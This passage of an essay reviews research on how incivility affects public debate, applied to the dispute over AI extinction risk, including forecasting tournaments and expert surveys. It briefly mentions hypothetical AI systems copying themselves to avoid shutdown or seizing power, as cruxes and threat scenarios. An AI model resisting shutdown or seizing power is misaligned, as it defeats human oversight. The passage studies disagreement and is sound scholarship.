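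That September, Popular Science's *Why We're Shutting Off Our Comments* (2013) quoted both claims to explain why the magazine was closing its comment sections. Its online editor reasoned that commenters shape public opinion, which shapes policy, which shapes which research gets funded. Columbia Journalism Review (2013) objected that the comments had swayed people with strong views but not the undecided. Scholars have also simplified the result. Rains (2017) cites the experiment as evidence that incivility can make the topic under discussion seem riskier, without mentioning that only some readers saw more risk and others saw less.

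Early press coverage also made the effect look larger. Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* (2013) repeats figures from a conference talk about participants who were already wary of nanotechnology. After civil comments, 46 per cent of them saw high risk and 43 per cent low risk, compared with 52 and 32 per cent after rude comments. The gap between the two shares grew from 3 points to 20, but the high-risk share rose by only 6 points. The low-risk share fell by 11 points, nearly half of which went to the group in between.

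Later work has not settled whether the effect is real. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?*, a 2020 research report from the University of Zurich, repeated the experiment with 162 people and added nuclear power as a second topic. It reports no effect for nanotechnology, and an effect for nuclear power that depended on people's prior attitudes. Dividing the participants between two topics and two kinds of comment left only about 40 in each group. That is far too few to detect an effect as small as the original, so neither result should carry much weight. In *Toxic Talk*, Anderson, Yeo and colleagues (2018) instead measured whether readers thought the blog post itself was biased. Conservatives who had seen uncivil comments perceived the most bias.

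Scheufele suggested in 2013 that insults might polarise people more on climate change, where readers have stronger feelings. That could also be true of AI now that politicians and newspapers argue about it, but this is a guess. If the nanotechnology result applies to AI, a rude thread about p(doom) would barely change the views of undecided readers and would push committed ones slightly further apart.

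Rudeness may have more effect on what readers believe about each other. In a 2014 study by Hwang, Kim and Huh, uncivil comments made people think that the public was more divided. *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication* offers one explanation from earlier research, that people treat the comments under a message as a sample of everyone who saw it. Someone who reads a string of insults between "doomers" and "shills" may therefore overestimate how far apart the two camps are, as partisans tend to do anyway.

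### Trust, and whether the other side has a case

For a study published in 2005, Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves hired actors to play two candidates for Congress on a television talk show. They filmed the same political arguments twice, first with the candidates politely taking turns, and then with them interrupting, raising their voices, sighing and rolling their eyes. People who watched the uncivil version trusted politicians and Congress less afterwards.

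Two years later Mutz reported experiments on what viewers thought of the side they opposed. Watching a televised debate helped people understand that side's reasons. But when the candidates were uncivil, or the camera showed them in close-up, viewers considered the opposing view less legitimate, meaning less like something a reasonable person could believe. This is probably the most worrying result in the field for the dispute about AI. A sceptic can hear and remember the argument that a machine might seek power without malice, yet still conclude that no reasonable person would accept it.

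A meta-analysis that combined the results of 35 studies found that political incivility lowered political trust by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.30. This is a small effect. A randomly chosen participant from the civil condition would be more trusting than one from the uncivil condition about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if incivility made no difference. The true effect may be smaller, because there were some signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. The effect was larger for video than for other media, and larger in American studies than in European ones.

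These experiments count very different behaviour as "incivility", from the sighs of Mutz's candidates to the swearing of the commenters on nanotechnology. Vargiu and Garzia, in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, argue that incivility is a perception that depends on the listener and the setting, not a property of speech itself. The word "doomer" partly supports this, since some people hear it as a description and others as a sneer. But people can still agree about clear cases, and most would take "idiot" as an insult.

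### Attention and memory

Mutz's experiments also showed why television producers like conflict. Viewers found the uncivil debates more entertaining, and skin sensors measured higher arousal. In her 2015 book, *In-Your-Face Politics*, she reports that incivility and close-ups also made people pay more attention, remember more of the content and pass it on.

In a 2023 study, Jeremy Frimer and colleagues used software to score the incivility of 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress. Incivility had risen by 23 per cent in about a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and politicians who got more of this approval for uncivil tweets were more uncivil afterwards. The link between incivility and approval is a correlation, and an outrageous event could produce both an angry tweet and a large audience.

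A field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. They persuaded people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. People in that group spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts were less toxic. This is consistent with Kennedy and Pronin's laboratory finding that hostility breeds hostility.

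### Rudeness from one's own side

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other side, as distinct from disagreement with it. In *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De-)Polarizes the Electorate* (2017 working paper, final version published 2019), Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues tried to separate incivility's effect on affective polarisation from the effects of other features of partisan news. Participants saw incivility from either their own party's media or the other party's.

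When the other party's media were rude, people liked that party less and their own more. Incivility from their own side made them substantially less polarised, according to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab, because they liked their own party less and the other party more. There was little evidence that people who dislike conflict reacted more strongly.

A speaker who insults the other camp may embarrass his own side. If this also happens in the AI dispute, a sceptic who mocks people worried about extinction will make them dislike sceptics, and will make some sceptics think a little better of the people he mocked. Holly Elmore's remarks about Amanda Askell could likewise make some people who want a pause think a little better of Anthropic. It is uncertain how far the comparison with party politics holds, since most Americans have identified with a party for years, and few people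 are that attached to a view about superintelligence.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran a field experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign and published it in *Science* in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 users and used a language model to reorder their feeds for ten days. It moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down some users' feeds and showed other users more of them. Feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about two points in the second. The effect was about the same for both parties.

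Two points is not much, but ten days is a short time, and the participants were reading their own feeds instead of five headlines chosen by a researcher. The result doesn't isolate rudeness, because a politely worded post that called for ignoring an election result would also have counted.

### What the speaker loses

In a series of studies published in 2018, Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka found that incivility lowered people's approval of politicians, including Donald Trump, even among the politicians' own supporters. The studies tested a popular theory that insulting opponents pleases a politician's supporters even if it repels everyone else. Frimer and Skitka named the rival theory the Montagu principle, after Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who wrote that civility costs nothing and buys everything.

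This finding is compatible with the likes that uncivil tweets receive, because the two concern different groups. The people who like tweets are a small, keen minority, while a survey also reaches supporters who dislike the incivility but say nothing. A speaker who judges his reputation by his replies will therefore overestimate how well an insult was received.

How much incivility hurts a speaker's reputation probably depends on who is speaking. Frimer and Skitka reported in 2020 that Americans hold their own party's leaders to a higher standard of civility than its ordinary members. A Harvard professor or a chief executive would then lose more by sneering than an anonymous poster, who has little reputation to lose.

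### Who stays in the conversation

The effect of incivility on participation is much less clear than its effect on trust. The same meta-analysis estimated it at −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08, so on average bystanders who saw incivility were about as willing to take part in politics as those who did not. The effect was more negative in Europe. *Is context the key?*, a study in three European countries, found that uncivil political conflict reduced people's intention to participate and their support for policies, but did not make them significantly more cynical. People with a low tolerance for disagreement were the most affected, while those with a high tolerance seemed unaffected.

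Incivility can change who takes part even when its average effect on participation is near zero. If it drives away one person who dislikes quarrels and attracts one who enjoys them, the number of participants stays the same but the conversation gets worse.

Targets of abuse have more reason to leave a debate than spectators do. In a 2023 study, Ivan Smirnov and colleagues examined 57 million comments on Wikipedia editors' personal discussion pages. After receiving a toxic comment, editors were less active in the short term, by the equivalent of half a day to two days of work each, and were more likely to stop editing altogether. The abuse was not randomly assigned, so disputes that would have discouraged the editors anyway could explain part of the pattern. Wikipedia editors are still quite a good model for the AI dispute, because they are volunteers with some expertise who argue in public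 and can stop whenever they like. Some scientists also report censoring themselves after online attacks.

Opponents who stay in a debate may respond to rudeness with rudeness. In an experiment published in 2022, people were more likely to think that a rude commenter meant to be aggressive if he disagreed with them. Perceiving aggression made them angrier and more anxious, but also more enthusiastic, and affected whether they planned to reply with arguments, hostility or both. A remark that the writer's friends take as a blunt joke can therefore seem like an attack to his opponents.

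### Do insults change minds?

Some experiments have found that political incivility helps persuade people, some that it hurts persuasion, and some that it makes no difference. Researchers have learned more about successful persuasion from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their views.

*Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) describes how the forum works. Posters state an opinion they hold but accept may be flawed, and give their reasons in at least 500 characters. Other users then challenge the opinion. A poster whose view changes awards a delta (the Greek letter) to the user who changed it and explains what changed. This gives researchers a public record of which arguments posters said changed their minds.

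*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared pairs of similar replies to the same opinion, only one of which had earned a delta. The wording of the reply mattered, particularly how it compared with the original post. Challengers who used different words from the poster did better. Successful replies also tended to use calmer language and more hedges, such as "it could be". Challengers who arrived early had an advantage. Those who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to earn a delta, but after about five rounds they had almost no chance.

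The data can't show that calm people win arguments because they are calm, since people who write calmly may also have better arguments. In a hypothetical group of 200 challengers, 100 are well prepared, of whom 20 are rude, and 100 are badly prepared, of whom 60 are rude. The well-prepared succeed 30 per cent of the time and the badly prepared 10 per cent, whatever their tone. Then 12 of the 80 rude challengers succeed (15 per cent), compared with 28 of the 120 polite ones (23 per cent). Politeness appears to help, although it has no effect in this example. Tan and colleagues reduced the problem by matching replies on the same opinion, but they could not match them on how well each writer had thought the issue through.

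The forum is also an unusual place to study the effect of insults, because its strict rules on good faith should make openly hostile comments rare and its posters have said in advance that they might be wrong. Even so, many of them did not change their minds. Unlike these posters, Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky have not asked anyone to change their views on AI doom. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to assign it at random, as they have in experiments that train people to sound receptive.

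### The case for harshness

People who defend harsh language make several arguments, and some have evidence behind them.

The best-supported argument for harshness is that it gets attention. A warning that nobody reads can't help anyone, and an unknown writer may have few other ways to be heard. But a larger audience can make the total effect worse. In an invented example, a polite post reaches 10,000 people and persuades 2 per cent of them, so the writer gains 200. A rude version reaches 30,000, persuades 1 per cent and puts off another 2 per cent, so he gains 300 and loses 600. A writer whose cause is almost unknown might still reasonably take the risk. But Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience without insulting his former colleagues, which suggests that such a writer may not need to be rude.

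Another argument is that anger shows the speaker is sincere. Someone who calmly says that everyone may soon die can seem not to believe it. Experiments reported by Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan in 2018 give the general idea some support. People who considered a political system illegitimate could see a candidate who flagrantly broke its norms as more authentic. The norm in question was mainly honesty, however, so a speaker might not want the comparison. Anger is also good evidence of sincerity only if showing it is harder or riskier for an insincere person than for a sincere one. On social media, an insult can win approval from strangers whether or not the speaker is sincere.

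Harshness might also break a false consensus, in which many people have doubts and each keeps quiet because the others do. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the classic evidence that dissent helps. He asked people to judge the length of lines after everyone else in the room, all working for him, had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. When one of the others gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often, and even a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made it easier to disagree. But Asch's dissenters said what they saw without insulting the group, so his results support blunt disagreement but are not evidence about the effects of contempt.

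A related argument is that extreme members of a movement make moderate ones look reasonable. In two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 that a radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. The radical tactics included property destruction, which is much more extreme than calling someone a sellout. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had earlier found that extreme protest, including inflammatory rhetoric, reduced support for the movement that used it. Harsh rhetoric might therefore help moderates while hurting the group that uses it, which would be of little use to PauseAI US if the main beneficiaries were safety researchers at Anthropic.

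Civility can also be harder for some people than for others. The Scientific American post describes Pharyngula, a science blog that was deliberately uncivil towards casual racism and sexism. One of its writers had promised "not to fetishize civility over justice". Its regular readers had a place where they did not have to argue politely that they were fully human. The post adds that readers who disliked this could find another blog. That is a good defence of a forum for people who already agree, and it would also apply to SneerClub. It works less well for a newspaper, a parliamentary hearing or a popular podcast, because the people who leave may be the ones a speaker or writer needed to persuade.

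### The evidence by outcome

The table leaves out violent metaphors, which raise a separate question about support for violence.

| Outcome | What incivility does | Strength of the evidence | Subject studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of a technology | No overall change; people with firm views may move slightly further apart | Weak: one large experiment and a very small, mixed replication | Risk |
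| Political trust | Lowers it a little | Fairly strong: a meta-analysis, with some signs of publication bias | Politics |
| Perceived legitimacy of opposing views | Lowers it | Moderate: controlled experiments, mostly by one researcher | Politics |
| Attention and memory | Increases them | Fairly strong for attention, moderate for memory | Politics, and social media in general |
| Dislike of the other side | Increases it when the other side is rude; reduces it when one's own side is | Moderate: few experiments vary who is rude | Politics |
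| Approval of the speaker | Lowers it, even among supporters | Moderate: several studies, mainly of politicians | Politics |
| Bystanders' willingness to take part | About zero on average; negative for some people | Moderate: a meta-analysis, with differences between countries | Politics |
| Targets' continued participation | Probably lowers it | Moderate: a very large record, but only a correlation | Neither (Wikipedia) |
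| Persuasion | Unclear | Weak: conflicting experiments; correlations from ChangeMyView | Politics and many other subjects |

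## What happens when opponents are surveyed, staged or made to work together

Experiments on incivility have mostly used strangers arguing about nanotechnology or American politics. Researchers have also surveyed people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, analysed what they say in interviews and paid them to argue with each other. In the most thorough of these studies, 22 people read, talked and made forecasts for eight weeks in 2023, and disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

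### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Critics often tell sceptics of AI risk that they would worry if they had done the reading. Severin Field looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

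The respondents agreed on more than the public dispute suggests. About 77 per cent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field's abstract rounds this to 78), and only 17 per cent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43 per cent also thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought that the risks are overstated and that researchers should still be concerned about them. This is a sensible position that neither "doomer" nor "denier" describes.

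Field found that people who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always switch off a badly behaved system and that the risks are overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry. He calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These correlations do not show that experts fall into two camps. The average response to several of the statements was close to the middle of the scale, so many respondents probably did not fully hold either view.

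The most quoted result concerns instrumental convergence, the argument that power is useful to a machine with almost any goal. In Field's survey, 21 per cent of the experts said they knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. His abstract overstates this by reporting that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but the gap is still striking for one of the basic arguments in the field.

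Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

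The most worried respondents in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. A sceptic could therefore argue that worried people would relax if they knew more about engineering, just as others argue that sceptics would worry if they knew more about safety research. Both arguments rely on how well respondents said they knew a term, since Field did not test their knowledge.

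Field ran one experiment that could have settled the direction of cause. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: a summary of the fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. Worry rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Some readers had plainly engaged with the text and disliked it. One objected that the authors "extrapolate naively" from a graph, and that on this reasoning transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest meaningful length in physics. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. If ignorance is the problem, five minutes of reading would also do little to correct it.

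The sample has other weaknesses, most of which Field admits. Nine out of ten people he wrote to did not answer, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The safety researchers came mainly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. When Field writes that safety researchers differ sharply from academics and engineers, he is therefore probably comparing seven people with more than fifty.

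### What podcast guests disagree about

Questionnaires show which statements people accept but reveal much less about how they reason from one to another. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to recover that reasoning from ordinary conversation. They took 493 episodes of the podcast presented by Lex Fridman, an interviewer popular with AI researchers and executives, and had language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

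The models sorted the premises into five types and paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same guest. In each conflicting pair, they looked for claims that could not both be true, then checked which of these contradictions would disappear if another were resolved. The contradictions that would remain are the root disagreements.

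Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what present systems can do. But LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves. Four of their other disagreements follow from this one. They also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun relies on many good AI systems to contain a bad one, as spam filters contain spam, and Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after extinction.

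Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement:

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems will stop bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex program has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
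| Evaluative | Extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Permanent control of AI would be a kind of perpetual motion machine | about 5% | about 4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and about a ninth are about values. Guests who disagreed about AI companions argued more about values and definitions, such as whether a friendship with a chatbot counts as friendship. So the method can detect disputes about values, although the results on companions come from few conclusions and are uncertain.

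The general finding is plausible, and it weakens the claim that the dispute exists because opponents do not care about humanity. But it depends a good deal on the question. When people are asked whether AI will kill everyone, their arguments concern causes and forecasts. Asking how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it would bring out more moral disagreement, and two people with the same p(doom) could disagree bitterly about the answer. Holly Elmore's quarrel with safety researchers at AI companies is partly moral in this way, because she thinks the decision belongs to elected governments.

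The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions, which they did by assuming that the speaker was coherent. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers, which is reassuring but covers a small part of the work. The more than 9,000 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, each of which appears many times. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition when they estimated the uncertainty, and still found an excess of causal and forecasting disagreements.

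One of their smaller findings bears on Steven Pinker's complaint that the case for doom piles one dubious assumption on another. Across all the topics in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. That difference is small enough that optimists have little basis for objecting to the number of assumptions in the pessimists' arguments. Pinker's argument that designed machines need not have the drives that evolution produces also appears in six of the optimists' chains of reasoning. The pessimists' most common reason, given by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue them without regard for people.

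### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a series held in Toronto, hosted a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, which made the final result 64 to 36 and won them the debate. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, puts the swing at four points. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected votes by email, and the people who replied may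 differ from the audience as a whole.

In the LessWrong thread *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, readers argued about what the result meant. One wondered whether the swing was within the margin of error. He noted that 92 per cent of the audience had said beforehand that they could change their minds, but thought they largely had not. Munk Debates (2023) likewise announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions.

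The three-point swing is a net change, so it does not show how many people changed their minds. If 13 per cent of the audience had abandoned the motion and 10 per cent had come round to it, the swing would also have been three points, although nearly a quarter of the audience had changed sides. Some swing against whichever side starts ahead is also to be expected, because that side has more supporters to lose. If 9 per cent of each side had switched for reasons that had nothing to do with who argued better, the supporters would have lost about 6 points and gained 3, which is almost exactly the swing recorded. To show how many people changed their minds, the organisers would have had to publish each voter's first and second answers together.

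We can therefore learn almost nothing from the vote about how good the arguments were. Pinker was right that such votes have a distorting effect, which was one of the reasons he gave for refusing a staged debate with Scott Alexander.

The viewers who wrote about the debate online were no more useful as judges. The writer who started the LessWrong thread thought Bengio and Tegmark had the strong arguments and was surprised that they lost. A commenter was equally surprised by this summary, because he thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. Each then took the other's reaction as a sign of poor reasoning, much as naive realists would. Bengio joined the discussion and politely corrected an error. The summary gave his estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent, but the figure was for superhuman AI, and he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

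Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, published a more useful account. He listed the places where the speakers had talked past each other, and he blamed his own side for some of them:

- LeCun thought there was no existential threat because engineers will solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to asking whether fire is a danger to cities. A resident might say no, because cities have fire brigades, while the chief of the fire brigade thinks about little else.
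- All four drifted into arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. If astronomers found a large meteor on course to hit the earth in a hundred years, nobody would refuse to call it a threat. Byrnes thought Bengio came close to conceding that the danger had to be less than 20 years away to matter.
- They slid from whether the threat exists to what governments should do about it. A person can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting Prohibition back.
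- Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation. Byrnes replied that this assumes the motion is false instead of showing it.
- Both sides mixed their arguments with hints about which sort of person believes what. He thought this was probably a good way to win a debate and a bad way to find the truth.

Byrnes's account also shows that LeCun and Mitchell, who argued on the same side, disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. LeCun thought it might come within 5 to 20 years, though by a different route from today's language models, and that people would keep it under control. Mitchell thought it would not arrive in the foreseeable future. LeCun's timeline was closer to Bengio's than to Mitchell's. A vote on the motion cannot record this disagreement, and a listener persuaded by both of them would have accepted two incompatible views.

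LeCun and Mitchell would also need different evidence to change their minds. Byrnes thought the main crux with LeCun was technical, because LeCun believed he knew roughly how to build an obedient human-level machine, while Byrnes believed the design would produce one with interests of its own. With Mitchell, Byrnes would start by asking how anyone could be more than 99 per cent sure that a technology is over 30 years away. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four speakers separately for The Hub (2023) before the debate, so he had an unusually good chance to find such cruxes and build the debate around them. Byrnes says that Griffiths instead drifted off the motion on stage, as did everyone else.

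The debate was civil enough. Mitchell annoyed some viewers by dismissing the fears as ungrounded speculation, but this was blunt disagreement with a claim and insulted nobody. Although the four experts were courteous and had a professional moderator and a paying audience, they did not identify their main points of difference, which a blogger worked out afterwards.

### A tournament for changing minds

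The Forecasting Research Institute tried to remove most of the obstacles that debating on a stage creates. Philip Tetlock, whose experiments on accountability Ziva Kunda reviewed, co-founded it. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Of these, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments but usually no special knowledge of these subjects.

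Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The institute then mixed the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to explain their views to each other, and finally gave each team another team's written reasoning to read. It rewarded good forecasts and persuasive explanations. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so for the longest-range questions the institute also asked participants to predict what other participants would say. This gave them a reason to find out what their opponents thought.

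The experts and superforecasters exchanged millions of words and barely converged. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Tetlock and his colleagues called it puzzling that rational people with an incentive to persuade each other failed to come closer after months of argument.

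Perhaps they had too little time for it, since the tournament covered every major danger to humanity, including plagues and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42 per cent of those who answered a follow-up question had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so part of the gap may reflect the groups' different social circles. The institute decided to try again with fewer people and a single subject.

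### Eight weeks, 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about existential risk from AI and 11 who were sceptical. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, a term for research that opponents carry out together, although the institute designed this study itself. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

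The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts, discussing them online and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.10 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent, so the ratio between them had fallen from 250 to about 170.

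Even this small change may have had little to do with persuasion. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not why they revised their figures. Because the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, some of them would probably have moved towards the middle anyway, just as a pupil who gets the best mark in one test usually does a little worse in the next.

This is the best evidence available on whether sceptics are sceptical because they haven't read the arguments. These 11 sceptics read them for the equivalent of two working weeks, alongside people who believed them, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Participants could also summarise each other's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards. Unfamiliarity may still explain the views of many of Field's respondents, who had mostly never encountered the ideas. But "you haven't read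 the literature" was plainly false of these 11 sceptics, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain scepticism.

The concerned participants, in turn, spent weeks hearing careful objections from people with excellent forecasting records, and most of their worry remained. This makes it hard to claim that such people are worried only because nobody outside their circle has challenged them.

### What would change their minds

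The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The institute scored each question by how much a person could expect the answer to change their own estimate, and by how much two people could expect it to bring their estimates closer together.

Take Clara and David, the imaginary pair who put the risk at 20 and 0.12 per cent, and suppose the question is whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. These numbers are invented:

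| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 25% | 4% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if yes | 26% | 0.6% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if no | 18% | 0.1% |

Each person's estimates for yes and no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average to their current estimate. Clara's average is 0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 18 = 20 per cent, and David's is 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.12 per cent. If the answer is no, the gap between them shrinks from 19.9 points to 17.9. If it is yes, the gap grows to 25.4, because Clara's estimate rises by 6 points and David's by only about 0.5. Using a chance of yes halfway between theirs (14.5 per cent), the expected gap is 0.145 × 25.4 + 0.855 × 17.9, or about 19.0 points, which is less than 5 per cent smaller than the current gap.

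Yet a yes would affect David far more than Clara, since it would multiply his estimate by five. If we compare their odds instead of subtracting percentages, a yes would bring them much closer together, reducing the ratio of her odds to his from about 208 to about 58. The value of a crux therefore depends on the scale, as did how much they would give up by splitting the difference.

The real participants' best cruxes were about as weak as this one. One of the strongest, which was very similar, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a comparable group would find that a system could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair of opponents. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. Several more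 years of progress without such a finding would reassure the concerned participants.

Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies and AI systems that seized power in harmful ways. So many public exchanges change no one's mind partly because each person presents the evidence that they would find persuasive themselves. Near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary AI abilities, which fill most newspaper articles about AI, were not strong cruxes for either group.

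The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. It would be well worth asking the same 11 people for their estimates again. If their estimates have not changed, they should be able to explain what the attack lacked as a demonstration.

### Why they stayed apart

The institute considered four explanations for why the gap persisted. It found moderate evidence against the first, that people had not tried or had not understood each other. The second was that they expected different things in the next few years, but the weak cruxes show that this explains only a little of the gap.

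The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long run, had more support. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. But the sceptics doubted that a clever machine would soon gain the physical means to kill everyone, or would have the goal of doing so, and they expected society to respond to warnings. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

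The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause any of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and a large fall in population or human well-being. The concerned group put the probability at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI would go badly was therefore about when and how badly. Many of the sceptics considered even their own low estimates for this century worryingly high. A journalist who reported only the 20 and 0.12 per cent figures would miss this, and anyone who called the sceptics complacent would be wrong about most of them.

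The last explanation was that the groups' disagreement about AI was one example of a wider disagreement about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. In Adam Elga's example, Ann and Beth likewise disagree about abortion because they disagree about a dozen related matters. Eight weeks is a short time to change somebody's view of history, and there is no reason to think that either group would have been more honest or more intelligent if it had given way.

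Koçak and colleagues compared their findings with this project's and conclude from both that people who disagree about AI risk differ mainly over causes, forecasts and what intelligence and control are, and much less over morals. They add that their software shows an outsider much of the same disagreement without months of meetings. That is true of the reasons people give, but podcast guests seldom say what they would believe if a particular test had a particular result. The collaboration got 22 people to say this in numbers.

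Courtesy and hard work did not narrow the disagreement much, but they made it easier for outsiders to understand. Before 2023, readers could see that some clever people gave risk estimates hundreds of times higher than others did. They can now see that the two sides agree about how capable AI will probably become but disagree about whether it would turn on people and how fast. They can also see that a demonstration of certain dangerous abilities would matter to both sides, and that neither side is too lazy or dim to follow the other's reasoning. If success means agreement, the project failed, and organisers who promise funders that opponents will converge will usually disappoint them.

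Neither project can show how much civility contributed. The institute had no comparison group that argued rudely for eight weeks, and none that did the reading without meeting anyone. Its participants had also volunteered for a long project and were paid to take opponents seriously, so they may have been easier to get along with than the people who argue about AI on X.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

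Some of the tournament's shorter forecasts have now come due. In September 2025, the institute compared them with events, including progress on four tests of AI ability. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

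| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
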